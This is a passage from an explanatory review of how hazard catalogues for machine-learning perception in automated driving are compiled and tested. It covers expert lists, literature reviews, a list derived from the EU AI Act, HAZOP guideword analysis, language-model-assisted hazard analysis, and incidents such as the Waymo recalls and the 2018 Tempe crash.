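They say the list comes from a comprehensive analysis of the state of the art in fields that include safety, ethics and security, but they give no search terms, inclusion rules or number of papers read. They also call the list preliminary, which is fair because they built it around the requirements of one industrial project, a network that detects a type of power-grid fault that can start wildfires. The hazards are therefore mainly those of deep neural networks. To show how the list works, they interviewed the project's lead data scientist, who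 was also the domain expert, for four hours in total, and they describe in detail how four hazards were handled. An exercise like this can show that an entry is irrelevant, as it did for discriminatory data, since the network takes only voltage and current as input. It is less suited to finding missing hazards, although the researchers expect further applications to reveal some.

The paper has no protocol, but it has a table that names the sources for every hazard. The table cites Willers and colleagues for eight of the 24 hazards. All nine of the first Bosch concerns have a counterpart among the 24, but for the counterparts of three (incomprehensible behaviour, unreliable confidence and unsuitable metrics) the table cites other works instead, so counting citations understates how much the two lists have in common.

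One of the other hazards is "poor model design choices". The Bosch list had no such entry in 2020 and gained a similar one, on the model building process, in 2024. A review can collect a concern before a group of experts thinks of adding it, but in this case the review may have picked up an idea that a Bosch author already had. One of the two sources in the table for this hazard is a survey of AI safety methods co-written by Stephanie Abrecht, an author of both Bosch lists.

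### When should reviewers stop?

A reviewer who relies on saturation counts the new entries each document adds and stops after several documents in a row add none. The source table for the 24 hazards can be used for a small test of this rule. Suppose a reviewer reads the table's five broad overviews in this order: the Bosch paper, a proposal for certifying machine-learning applications, the survey that Abrecht helped to write, a paper on the sources of risk in AI systems, and a technical report on functional safety and AI from the standards bodies ISO and IEC.

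| Document | Hazards for which the table cites it | New hazards | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willers and colleagues | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Certification proposal | 5 | 4 | 12 |
| Survey of AI safety methods | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Paper on sources of risk | 9 | 6 | 19 |
| ISO/IEC technical report | 7 | 0 | 19 |

The table records only where Schnitzer and colleagues cite a document, which may contain more, so the numbers are only illustrative. After the survey, the reviewer has good reason to think that few hazards remain to be found, because only one of the survey's seven was new. The next document then adds six: an unsuitable degree of automation, too little transparency for users, missing hardware requirements, discriminatory data, privacy violations and data poisoning (an attack that plants malicious examples in the training data).

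The survey seemed to confirm the list because it covered much the same subject as the earlier documents and shared an author with one of them. The paper on sources of risk approached AI from another direction. After the technical report the count is zero again, but this still proves little. Five of the 24 hazards, including insufficient documentation and the problems of synthetic data, are still missing because they come from documents on narrower subjects.

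Saturation thus depends on the variety of the documents as well as their number. If fifty papers all start from the Bosch list, the fifty-first will probably add nothing, even if many concerns have never been written about. Before accepting saturation, a stricter reviewer could require that the last few documents come from a different field or from authors who do not cite the earlier ones. None of the reviews above reports such a check.

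A much larger review, the AI Risk Repository, shows how much documents can differ in the risks they cover when they don't all come from the same circle. Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT first released this database in 2024. They searched publication databases, followed citations and asked experts for further documents, and kept only those that classify AI risks in a structured way. The first version sorted 777 risks from 43 documents under 23 headings, and later updates have added more. In the first version, the average document covered about a third of the headings, and the broadest covered about 70 per cent.

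The repository covers AI as a whole, including fraud and disinformation, so these figures do not measure how good the lists for driving are. They show that authors can publish what they regard as an orderly classification of a field and leave out most of what their colleagues would include. Even the figure of a third is probably too high, because Slattery and colleagues fitted their headings to the same documents. A risk that none of the 43 mentions has no heading, so omitting it does not lower any document's score.

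### A list drawn from a law

One way to avoid repeating the concerns in earlier literature is to search a text that engineers did not write for each other. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) does this with the EU AI Act. The act sets requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 8 to 15 but does not list the risks those requirements are meant to address.

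The researchers split these articles at every numbered unit and at every "shall", "must" or "may" that introduces a separate obligation or permission, which gave 111 statements. They removed seven permissions, seven statements that only introduce others, six addressed to the European Commission and similar bodies or to parts of the act itself, and four from Article 8, which only orders compliance with the other articles. That left 87 requirements. Because the rules rely on visible features of the text, another team applying them should get much the same list.

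Four raters then assigned each requirement to one of three categories, depending on whether it addresses a risk specific to AI, demands a process or demands a document. They could add a secondary category, and they rated their confidence in each choice as low (0.33), medium (0.66) or high (1). The score of a category c is the sum

σ_c = Σⱼ wⱼ · r_c,ⱼ

where wⱼ is the confidence of rater j, and r_c,ⱼ is 1 if that rater chose the category and 0 if not. The category with the highest score wins. If two raters see a risk with high confidence and two see only a process with low confidence, the risk category wins by 2 to 0.66. In the end 27 requirements addressed an AI-specific risk, 40 demanded a process and 20 a document.

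Raters who saw such a risk also named its source in their own words. They wrote 107 labels for 44 requirements, including 17 requirements where at least one rater saw a risk but the vote went against it. Two researchers, working separately and without knowing who had written each label, merged labels with the same meaning and discarded those they could not trace to the wording of the act. They settled their differences by discussion and arrived at 40 risk sources: 17 about data, 13 about how people and the system work together, and 10 about technical weaknesses and attacks.

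Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues leave a formal comparison with earlier lists to future work, but even a simple comparison with the two Bosch lists, the ten challenges, the Tampere list and the 24 hazards shows that they include sources of risk that none of those lists has as an entry. Most of these concern people, such as automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), overseers who lack the necessary skill, and systems that offer no way to intervene or to stop them. The review by Adler and colleagues had excluded systems in which a person makes the final decision. The act requires human oversight, so these risks are hard to miss there.

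Another addition is bias that reinforces itself through feedback loops, which matters for driving. A manufacturer might use its own detector to label new recordings from its cars. If the detector overlooks people in wheelchairs, the new labels will miss them too, and each round of retraining will reinforce the omission. A catalogue entry for poor labels or biased data would cover one round of this, but it wouldn't make an engineer think of the loop.

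The act also has gaps. Schnitzer and colleagues point out that its risk-related requirements do not explicitly address distribution shift, although lists of AI risks typically include it, as both Bosch lists and the list of 24 hazards do. An engineer who relied on the act alone would miss this concern, which almost every specialist would name first, but the act does cover the stop button, which specialists might forget.

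The new list may not be independent of the old ones. All four raters worked in AI engineering or research at the same institution, and the researcher who led this study had also led the work on the 24 hazards. One of the 40 sources is "inaccurate data labels", which the driverless-train example had already treated under the same name. The act mentions labelling as a step in preparing data, and the raters added the idea that labels could be inaccurate. The raters agreed least on whether a requirement addresses an AI-specific risk, which is the category that matters here. Their agreement was 0.61 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and for one pair of raters it was only 0.46. The researchers say that agreement among people with such similar backgrounds shows consistency and not correctness. A lawyer or an accident investigator might have read other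 risks into the same sentences.

Unlike a search of the literature, this review could cover all of its source material, because the text is finite. The researchers examined every requirement in it, so they needed no stopping rule. They still describe their result as a minimum and as version 0, because Article 9 requires providers to identify all known and foreseeable risks of their system. Article 9 contains 18 of the 87 requirements, and the raters classed all 18 as demands for a process. It leaves providers to name the risks themselves, and they will probably begin with a published catalogue.

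## How does guideword analysis generate entries, and how much does it cover?

Guideword analysis starts from a model of the system rather than from experts' memories or published papers. Engineers divide the system into parts and apply a fixed set of prompts to every part, including those that have never caused trouble.

The best-known method of this kind is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers have used for about fifty years. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) describes its four steps. A team of specialists agrees on the scope, then represents the system as nodes, each with a function, and the flows between them. For each node, the team combines attributes, such as flow, with guidewords, short prompts such as "no", "more" or "reverse". Each combination describes a deviation from the design,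 and the team looks for its causes, the hazards it creates and ways to mitigate them.

Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a chemical reactor. Under "no flow", the team considers a stopped pump and an overheating reactor. Under "reverse flow", it considers the reactor's contents running back into the cooling water. An engineer who has never seen that happen might not have thought of it, but the team has to consider it because the guideword is on the worksheet.

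HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the design intent. This works for a pipe, because somebody decided how much water it should carry, but less well for a neural network, because training never specifies the right output for most images.

### From the light source to the algorithm

In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision to work out what a set of test images has to contain. They produced a checklist of visual hazards, meaning conditions in the scene or the sensor that make a vision task hard. They also considered fault tree analysis, which works back from a known accident to its causes, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the ways components can fail. They chose HAZOP because it works even when engineers know little about the system at the outset, and because the guidewords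 stimulate the imagination.

Their model follows the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, reflects off objects and enters the camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. Information may be lost at any stage. A hazard is any circumstance that causes a loss, and the analysts file it under the stage where the loss first occurs. The model has seven stages, called locations: light sources, the medium, the single object, several objects together, the camera's optics and mechanics, the camera's electronics, and the algorithm.

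Each location has parameters. The medium, for example, has five: transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The seven locations have 52 parameters between them. To the seven standard guidewords ("no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than") Zendel and colleagues added five about space, such as "close/remote", and five about time, such as "faster/slower". This gives a grid of

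17 guidewords × 52 parameters = 884 combinations.

The analysis took a year. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger write in a short account of the project that nine experts took part. At least three of the 2015 paper's authors covered each location. The contributors worked in parallel, then compared and discussed their results. A combination counted as meaningful if any contributor found an interpretation for it. Some combinations made no sense, such as "close" and "remote" for the camera's electronics, while others had several meanings. The analysis produced 947 entries in total.

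Applying the guideword "no" to the parameter "texture" of the location "object" gives the deviation of an object without texture, such as a freshly painted white wall, which looks uniform in the image. To get from this deviation to a hazard, the analyst has to know how vision algorithms work. A stereo algorithm finds the same point in images from two cameras mounted side by side and uses the shift in its position to calculate its distance. On a blank wall every point looks like its neighbours, so the hazard in the list is that the algorithm cannot match points reliably.

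The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* itself shows how far a single parameter can go. These are some of its entries for the position of a light source:

| Guideword | Deviation | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| No | The position of the light source is unknown | The algorithm cannot match a shadow to its source and may take the shadow for an object |
| Less | The source is close to the camera | Some parts of the image are too bright and others too dark |
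| Part of | Only part of the source is in view | Overexposed patches, and reflections from the lens |
| In front of | The source is in the scene, facing the camera | Overexposure, and glare that spreads across the image |
| Behind | The source is behind the camera | Short, faint shadows, and transparent objects that the algorithm may miss |
| Temporal aperiodic | The source moves irregularly | The same scene changes its appearance unpredictably |

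The entry for "in front of" covers low sun, which a team could overlook if it described its ODD only by rain, wind and time of day. An analyst who applies this guideword to a light source would almost certainly think of it.

Low sun on a wet road is harder to generate with guidewords because it combines two deviations, in the position of the light and the reflectance of the road. Most entries vary one parameter at a time. For several light sources in a regular pattern, the checklist includes only the note that the consequences depend on the combined parameters. The guideword "as well as" and the location for several objects cover some interactions, but nobody has worked through them all. Analysing the 884 combinations individually took nine people a year, and they form 390,286 pairs. This is a serious limit because dangerous road scenes often need two or three unfavourable conditions at once.

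### What the stereo test measured

Zendel and colleagues applied the checklist to stereo vision. They simplified the task to two fixed, perfectly synchronised cameras with grey images and no memory of earlier frames. The algorithm had to work in indoor rooms and on roads, including in rain, fog and snow. Six vision experts went through all 947 entries and judged 289 relevant and 552 not applicable. The remaining 106 could not be decided from test images alone. More than half of the list did not apply, which is normal for a generic checklist, since a system that uses only grey images, for example, has no use for most entries about colour.

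The experts next searched three public datasets for the 289 relevant hazards.

| Dataset | Image pairs | Hazards found | Share of the 289 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middlebury 2006, indoor scenes | 26 | 34 | 12% |
| Middlebury 2014, indoor scenes | 23 | 57 | 20% |
| KITTI, road scenes | 194 | 76 | 26% |

The three datasets would contain only 167 of the 289 hazards even if no hazard occurred in more than one, so at least 122 were in none of them. The missing hazards included many effects of the sensor, the medium and several light sources at once. This is probably the most useful result for someone who builds datasets, because each missing hazard describes a test image that somebody should record.

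To find out whether the hazards really cause errors, the experts outlined areas of the images where they saw one. Six stereo algorithms then processed the images. The algorithms calculate a shift d, in pixels, for each point, and the distance follows from Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length in pixels and B is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 700 pixels and cameras half a metre apart, a shift of 10 pixels means 35 metres, while a shift of 8 pixels means about 44 metres. Zendel and colleagues counted a pixel as wrong if its shift was off by more than 2 pixels. They divided the number of wrong pixels in an area by the number of pixels with a known true value, and compared the result inside the outlines with that for the whole image:

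R = e_marked / e_whole

R was above 1 for all 18 combinations of algorithm and dataset. It ranged from 1.05 to 2.23, and ten values were above 1.6. As a control, the researchers placed boxes of the same size at random positions. The error inside these boxes was about the same as for the whole image, so the higher error in the marked areas came from their location, not their size.

The results for KITTI were erratic. Its true distances come from a laser scanner, which has trouble with many of the same things as cameras, such as reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials. The scanner supplied values for 46 per cent of the pixels overall but only 37 per cent of those inside the outlines, the areas that mattered most to the test.

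The experiment supports the claim that the listed hazards are hard on average. It does not show that every entry is hard, because a few harmless entries might barely change the average. Zendel and colleagues also report no comparison with experts who marked difficult areas without the checklist. A specialist in stereo vision already knows that blank walls are difficult, so part of the effect may come from the specialist's own knowledge rather than the list.

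The experiment cannot show that no hazard is missing, because it starts from the entries and looks for errors. To test for missing hazards, one would have to start from the errors, wherever in the image they occurred, and check whether each matched an entry. The annotations do not allow this because the experts needed to mark each hazard only once per dataset. An error outside the outlines may therefore belong to a listed hazard that nobody marked there or to a hazard that nobody has listed.

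All six algorithms also date from before deep learning became the main approach to stereo vision. People designed the algorithms' matching steps, so an expert can predict from the design that a blank wall will cause trouble. A trained network may handle the blank wall because it has learned what walls look like, but fail on a pattern that no expert would have marked.

### Exhaustive, but not final

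Near the beginning of the 2015 paper, Zendel and colleagues aim for an "exhaustive checklist" that engineers could use to ensure their test datasets are complete. At the end they write that the list "is not considered final" and that they will update it with lessons from evaluations, tests and systems in operation. Their shorter article invites anyone to contribute improvements.

The two remarks are about different things. The grid is finite, so a team can work through all of it, but there is no limit on what analysts can write into each combination. One person may think of three deviations for a guideword, and someone else may think of a fourth. Even the first sense of "exhaustive" needs a qualification, because the *CV-HAZOP Checklist* has only the word "MISSING" for a light source whose position is spatially periodic, and for three other combinations involving a light source's position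 or spectrum. The analysts may have found no sensible interpretation, although a tunnel with evenly spaced lamps, which cast a regular pattern of light and shadow on the road, seems to be one.

The list has grown since. Zendel's doctoral dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications* (2023), puts the number of entries at over 1,000, at least 54 more than in 2015. It is hard to know how much of this growth comes from new discoveries. The checklist's rows are numbered from 0 to 1,469, and many only add another consequence of a deviation already listed. A partly visible light source, for instance, takes up four rows. Other rows only refer the reader elsewhere. Depending on what one counts, the same analysis has 884, 947 or 1,470 items, so a larger number does not by itself mean better coverage.

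The dissertation also describes how Zendel used the list to build WildDash, a dataset of road scenes for testing whether networks can label each part of an image correctly under difficult conditions. For the later WildDash 2, which is large enough for training, classifiers sped up the selection by searching for frames with visual hazards. This is a sensible way to find difficult images, but it carries gaps in the list over to the dataset. If a hazard has no entry, nobody trains a classifier to find it, the dataset contains it only by chance, and a network can score well without being tested on it.

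Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger hoped to replace a million kilometres of test driving with the right 100 kilometres. This is safe only if the list contains nearly everything the longer drive would have revealed.

### What has no place in the model

The checklist covers bad labels, although the model runs only from light to an algorithm's output and leaves out the people who label images. "Models" is one of the six parameters of the location "algorithm". Combining it with "other than" produced an entry on errors in the training data, with "label noise" in brackets. Combining it with "reverse" produced an entry on training data in which good cases count as bad and bad ones as good.

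Other guidewords led to further entries about training, such as a model learning too few variants of its task ("part of") and training stopping too early ("before"). "After" led to an entry about a system that keeps learning during operation and eventually treats recurring critical situations as normal, which is a more interesting hazard than most in the reviews and expert lists.

These entries show that good prompts can lead analysts to consider things that aren't in the diagram, but they all come from one parameter, "Models", which accounts for 52 of the 193 rows about the algorithm. Camera calibration, a much narrower subject, accounts for 38. This reflects the vision systems of the time, which depended heavily on geometry. An analyst drawing the diagram today would probably give training data its own location, with parameters such as origin, labels and balance, and would get 17 prompts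 for each parameter.

None of the rows about the algorithm covers data leakage, such as the mixing of training and test images. The method traces the path from light source to algorithm and defines a hazard as a loss of information between the scene and the output. Leakage causes no such loss, so the method misses it. The network gives the same outputs on the road whether or not its developers mixed the images, but the mixing leads them to overestimate how well it works.

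It also misses uninterpretable networks and performance metrics that don't account for safety. Both are on the Bosch lists, but neither has an entry among the algorithm rows.

Guideword analysis also produced a concern that has no entry of its own in either Bosch list. Applying "slower" to "real-time performance", another of the six parameters, identified the possibility that software takes much longer than expected and delivers its results too late. A group discussing data and robustness can forget speed, but it has to consider speed when the worksheet includes it.

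The model also has no location for a car's radar, because all information about the scene arrives as light in the model. It stops at the algorithm, so it leaves out the planner that uses the algorithm's output and the driver. A team can cover every combination of the model's locations, parameters and guidewords, and this can be easy to check, but that coverage excludes hazards that arise at locations missing from the model.

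### Guidewords for a component that learns

The obvious remedy is to add the missing parts to the model. Qi and colleagues do this with a method called HILLS, which they illustrate on an autonomous underwater vehicle. A neural network finds a dock in the vehicle's camera images, and a planner steers the vehicle towards it. The researchers divide this system into three levels and conduct a separate HAZOP on each.

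The system level covers the user, the hardware and the transmission of data. The second level covers the life cycle of the network, with data collection, labelling, preprocessing, the choice of hyperparameters (settings that engineers fix before training), deployment and localisation as its nodes. The inner level covers feature extraction and object detection inside the network. Problems at the two lower levels count as latent hazards because a wrong label, for example, cannot sink a vehicle directly.

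Some of the usual guidewords are kept but change meaning. "Less", for example, now refers to an amount of data instead of a volume of liquid. Qi and colleagues add five others: "wrong", "invalid", "incomplete", "perturbed" (for data that an attacker has altered) and "incapable" (for data that nobody can label). Applied to labelling, "wrong" gives a wrong label, caused by a labeller's mistake. This can lead to low prediction accuracy, and one mitigation is a sanity check of the labels. "Incapable" gives data too incomplete to label properly, a problem that a general warning about label quality might not bring to mind.

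HILLS thus gives labelling a node of its own. But none of the paper's eleven nodes covers splitting the data or testing the network, and the life cycle goes directly from choosing the hyperparameters to deployment. Leakage and misleading metrics are therefore missing again, although the new model is much closer to the training process.

Some entries about the network's internals are also not very informative. In one, "imprecise extracting" of features leads to "wrong outputs" because the network has too few layers, and the suggested mitigation is to use more layers. "Wrong" fits nearly everything, so it helps an analyst imagine a specific problem much less than a guideword like "reverse" does.

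Qi and colleagues hope to cover all potential hazards, but they let a team skip the inner level of the analysis once it has found and mitigated all hazards at the other levels. That rule is circular, because a team that knew it had found every hazard would not need the analysis. Qi and colleagues connect the levels by looking for matching guidewords, so that "no action" by the vehicle might be traced to "no localisation" by its software. They concede that the choice of guidewords is subjective and that the approach only works if the analysts happen to choose the same words. They also sketch a network of probabilities linking threats, causes and mitigations, but they give only illustrative numbers and leave its practical use as an open problem.

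HAZOP looks for deviations, so it can also miss hazards that involve none, such as those described in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components* (Smith, Denney and Pai, 2020). Suppose the training data for a lane-keeping system contains no temporary or removed lane markings. On a road where workers have moved the lanes, the network may correctly measure the distance to an old marking, causing the car to drift into the neighbouring lane. An analyst who asked how the distance could be "more" or "less" than the true one would miss this hazard.

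Smith and colleagues therefore sort outputs by whether they are accurate and whether they are expected, meaning in line with what the developers saw when they validated the network. The old lane marking is an output that is expected and accurate but still dangerous. An unexpected but accurate output comes from an unmanned aircraft that learned through trial and reward to avoid collisions by banking left. This is often fine, but when another aircraft suddenly approaches head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, and a left turn can be catastrophic.

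The four combinations cover every dangerous output, because each output is either expected or not and either accurate or not. But the combinations are very coarse, so an engineer still has to ask what in the development process could lead to each one. For expected outputs with an error, Smith and colleagues name poor sampling of the training data, a training objective that takes too little account of safety thresholds, and validation that does not cover the relevant operating conditions. For unexpected outputs, they suspect a shift in the data and insufficient validation. These are examples and hypotheses, not the result of a search through every step of training.

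FMEA could supply that search, and Smith and colleagues intend their categories to be used alongside it. The engineers would list the steps of the training process and write down how each one can fail. They are likely to think of leakage between the training and test sets only if the list includes the step of dividing the recordings into those sets. FMEA therefore requires engineers to list steps instead of hazards, which is usually easier because they can observe their own work and record what they do.

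Another approach is to analyse data in its own right, as a "first-class citizen" of safety analysis alongside hardware and software. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (2025), a professional network of safety engineers, takes this approach in *Data Safety Guidance*, which includes a list of data categories, a set of HAZOP guidewords for data, and an appendix on machine learning covering topics such as sensor data, coverage and dataset diversity. To show why data needs its own analysis, the guidance describes a collection of incidents, including one in which a spreadsheet silently deleted Covid-19 test results. The software and hardware may both have worked as designed, so an analyst who looked only at those could have missed the problem. Applying the guideword "part of" to the table of results would quickly suggest that rows could be missing.

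A labelled set of driving images is also data, so these guidewords suit it better than ones about light. The first draft of the guidance dates from January 2014, but it had no appendix on the risks of AI and autonomy until the edition of February 2025. Revising the prompts almost every year is probably better than treating them as finished, but an analysis based on an early edition has to be redone from time to time.

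### Language models as analysts

Large language models have been tried on the slow, repetitive work of filling in a large grid, with mixed results so far. *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?* (2026) reports that only 19 to 37 per cent of the generated scenarios were semantically valid (roughly, that they made sense as HAZOP scenarios). The suggested safeguards were mostly procedural measures, such as instructions for staff, and varied little. The article comes from the process-safety field, and its figures may already be too pessimistic because stronger models have come out since it went to press in 2025.

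The reported rates still allow a rough estimate. A language model could easily write one scenario for each of the 390,286 pairs in the *CV-HAZOP* grid, which no human team would attempt. At those rates, between 246,000 and 316,000 of the scenarios would be invalid, and sorting them out would take time from the few people who can judge them.

In *AI-assisted HAZOP*, a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) give the model a smaller role. They use it in the early stages of identifying hazards for a portable water production system, prompting it in several steps, showing it worked examples and asking it to reason step by step. System experts then review the results for coverage, accuracy and usefulness. Fulford and colleagues regard the model as support for a conventional HAZOP and say that some tasks still call for caution.

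Others have reached similar conclusions about the division of labour. Fraunhofer IKS's *From "ChatGPT, list hazards" to reliable hazard identification* rejects simply asking a language model for a list in a single request, because the answers are often inconsistently structured and hard to trace. It argues that a sufficiently comprehensive set of hazards typically takes expert workshops and several rounds of review. In *AI Powered Failure Mode and Effect Analysis in Safety Critical Industry* (2026), a language model reads architecture diagrams, extracts the components and predicts how they could fail, and people check the result. This could save a good deal of drafting. But a diagram of the finished vehicle normally shows the camera, the network and the brakes, not the people who labelled the images. The model would also need a diagram of the training process to suggest anything about the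 labelling.

Measured coverage also depends on the reference used for comparison. Seldon (2025), in *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models*, compares safety documents from language models with those of experienced engineers. This can show whether a model keeps up with engineers, but a hazard that both overlook counts as agreement. Expert reviewers who assess coverage have a similar difficulty, since they can notice that an entry is missing only if they would have thought of it themselves. Language models are also trained on published texts, which may include the catalogues they are supposed to extend.

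A more demanding test would use a system with a long record of incidents. The analysts would get only the design and the guidewords, and someone else would count how many of the recorded causes appeared in their list. If a language model did the analysis, the incidents would have to be absent from its training data.

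## What have road incidents and collected failures shown to be missing?

Expert groups, literature reviews and guideword analyses all depend on somebody imagining a failure or reading about one. Engineers can also start from failures that have already happened, on the road or in testing, and check whether the catalogue has an entry for each cause. A single cause that fits no entry shows that the catalogue does not cover every kind of concern, so incidents are a harder test than agreement among experts. ISO 21448 requires manufacturers to keep monitoring their vehicles in the field, and Abrecht and colleagues expect this monitoring to uncover unknown problems that engineers can then add to the specification.

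Incidents rarely come with a cause attached, though, and most of the work goes into finding one.

### From an event to an entry

To turn an incident into a catalogue entry, engineers must record the event, reconstruct its chain of causes, generalise from it to a kind of event, and compare that kind with those already in the catalogue. A collision on 8 May 2026 illustrates these steps.

A driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, came to a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. An officer signalled it to stop, and it stopped at the line, according to *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, TecnoAndroid's Italian article about Waymo's filing with the US regulator. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer. The junction looked clear, and the car rolled forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to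 AutoSpies' summary of the same filing, *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*.

An engineer works back from the collision and asks at each step whether a different output would have prevented it. The car needed a way to keep the order to stop in force while a passing vehicle hid the officer. A sharper camera would not have helped, because it could not have seen through the vehicle. The software may have dropped the officer from its model of the scene when the sensors lost him, which is a perception problem. Or it may have kept him in the model but treated his signal as expired, which is a planning problem.

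The third step, deciding how broadly to describe the kind, is a matter of judgement. "A police officer hidden by traffic" is so narrow that a catalogue of such entries would only list individual incidents. "The car acts on incomplete information" is so broad that it would fit a great many crashes. "The car loses track of what it can no longer see" falls between the two. Engineers can test for that with a cyclist who disappears behind a van or a traffic light behind a lorry, so it meets the criterion that Abrecht and colleagues use for dividing entries. Another team could reasonably choose a different wording from the same facts.

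Brittleness is the closest of the fourteen concerns, but a flickering detection counts as brittle because the scene hardly changes. Here the scene did change, and a detector that found no officer in the image was right. Abrecht and colleagues also mention heavily hidden pedestrians, but as an example of what a single type of sensor may be unable to learn to detect. They limit their list to non-recurrent networks, which carry no internal memory from one input to the next, so the list is unlikely to have an entry for forgetting. The collision therefore points to a kind of concern that is absent from the list, although a defender of the list can answer that Abrecht and colleagues openly excluded the subject.

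The comparison can end in four ways. If the perception output was neither wrong nor missing, the problem lay outside perception, for example in the planner or with a remote operator. If the output was wrong or missing and none of the fourteen concerns describes the source, the list lacks that kind of concern. If one of them does describe the source but the developers hadn't known about this particular case, the incident is an unforeseen instance of a listed kind. If they had known about it, they left a listed concern untreated or did too little about it.

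### What each source of failures leaves out

Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, has required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. These reports can reveal concerns that a catalogue lacks, but they leave out failures that don't cause a crash. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses in 2025 and into closed freeway lanes in the autumn of 2026, but Waymo reported no collisions from either, so the crash data would not include these events.

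Recall filings fill some of this gap. A recall is a formal notice that vehicles have a safety defect, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update. The manufacturer fills in a standard form, which has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left this field empty in three NHTSA filings: *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) on school buses, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) on flooded roads, and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) on freeway construction zones. It explained the defects elsewhere on the form, but mostly as behaviour of the whole vehicle. The form was evidently designed for parts, since it has fields for a part number and the supplier's tier, and it has none for training data or labels.

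Of the links in the ISO 21448 chain, a recall report gives the hazardous behaviour and sometimes the output insufficiency. The functional insufficiency behind it is usually a guess, and the safety concern behind that is even more of one. Engineers who place an incident on a list of concerns therefore have to supply the concern themselves.

Investigation reports are much more detailed. The National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, almost second by second. But such reports are rare and take a long time (the Tempe findings came out about twenty months after the crash), and investigators have their own priorities. All six recommendations in the Tempe report concern oversight, such as state permits for testing and the company's safety management, and none concerns how the software recognised people.

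Whether an incident enters any of these records also depends on who sees it. NHTSA told Waymo in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) that it had opened its school bus investigation after a media report of one incident. Austin's school district could then document many more because its buses carry cameras that record passing vehicles. In November 2025, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Waymo about a letter citing 19 such incidents. Waymo's recall filing the next month mentioned 12 traffic citations. The two counts may be consistent, because not every incident leads to a citation and Waymo counted only those it linked to one defect. When a robotaxi passes too close to a cyclist, there is no comparable record outside the company.

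Corner-case datasets can be built without waiting for incidents. They collect images that people consider unusual or difficult, such as an overturned truck or an animal on the road. Abrecht and colleagues suggest that engineers use a systematic scheme of visual corner cases to decide what their data should cover. These datasets are limited by people's judgment of what is unusual. Abrecht and colleagues point out that some rare cases are easy for a network, and that a "case" may be a driving situation or just a changed patch of pixels, which no collector would think to photograph. A dataset of single images also cannot capture the hidden officer, because nothing in any one image is wrong.

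Automated searches look for difficult cases without a person having to say what is difficult. Suppose a detector misses 300 of the 10,000 labelled people in a test set, or 3 per cent, and that these include 40 of the 100 wheelchair users in the set. Without the wheelchair users, the miss rate would be 260 out of 9,900, or about 2.6 per cent, so a severe failure on this group raises the overall rate by less than half a percentage point. If the developers have recorded who uses a wheelchair, they can calculate the group's miss rate separately, which is called slice-based evaluation. If they haven't, a program can group the images by visual similarity and rank the groups by error rate. A person then looks at the worst groups and tries to say what the images in each have in common.

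Some of those groups will turn up by chance. If the true miss rate were 3 per cent everywhere, a group of 20 people would have about a 2 per cent chance of containing three or more misses, which is at least five times the average rate. A search through 1,000 such groups would turn up about 21 of these, so engineers have to check every suspicious group on new images. The search also covers only recorded data and relies on the labels, so people whom the annotators skipped never show up as errors.

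### Tempe and the people who cross anywhere

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle from Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving at 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe when a woman pushing a bicycle crossed the road ahead of it, where there was no crosswalk. According to the NTSB, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was roughly 100 metres away. A car braking hard from that speed stops in about 30 metres.

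The software classified the pedestrian first as a vehicle and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It kept tracking her but did not predict her path correctly, and the car did not slow down for her. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the software calculated that a collision was imminent and that its permitted braking could not prevent it. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard merely to soften an impact, and relied on the human operator to take over. The operator was looking down towards a phone on which she was streaming a television show. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph and killed her.

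The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) quoted the investigators' explanation that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Streetsblog SF (2019) reported from the same findings that the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. The newsletter article *Blind Spot* adds that each new classification reset the tracking, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. The NTSB stated that the tracking continued until the crash, which is consistent with *Blind Spot* only if the software kept the object but discarded its past positions. If so, the Tempe crash was partly a failure of memory, like the case of the hidden officer eight years later.

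Uber's engineers surely intended the car to avoid anyone on the road, but they designed the system on the assumption that pedestrians would be at crosswalks. This mismatch was a more basic problem than the apparent brittleness of the changing labels, and it matches the concern that Abrecht and colleagues call misalignment of intention, specification and implementation. Correct recognition 5.6 seconds before impact would very probably have saved the woman's life, and Uber told the NTSB that its later software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

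Tempe therefore counts as an unforeseen instance of a listed kind, with two reservations. First, "unforeseen" is questionable, because it is not unusual for people to cross a road away from a crosswalk, and the city had put up four signs at this spot forbidding it. The city counted 66 pedestrians there on one day in June 2018, although a nearby concert probably raised the number. Second, much of what went wrong had little to do with perception. Uber had removed the second operator from its test cars and rarely checked how the remaining one behaved, and the Volvo's own collision-avoidance system was inactive during tests.

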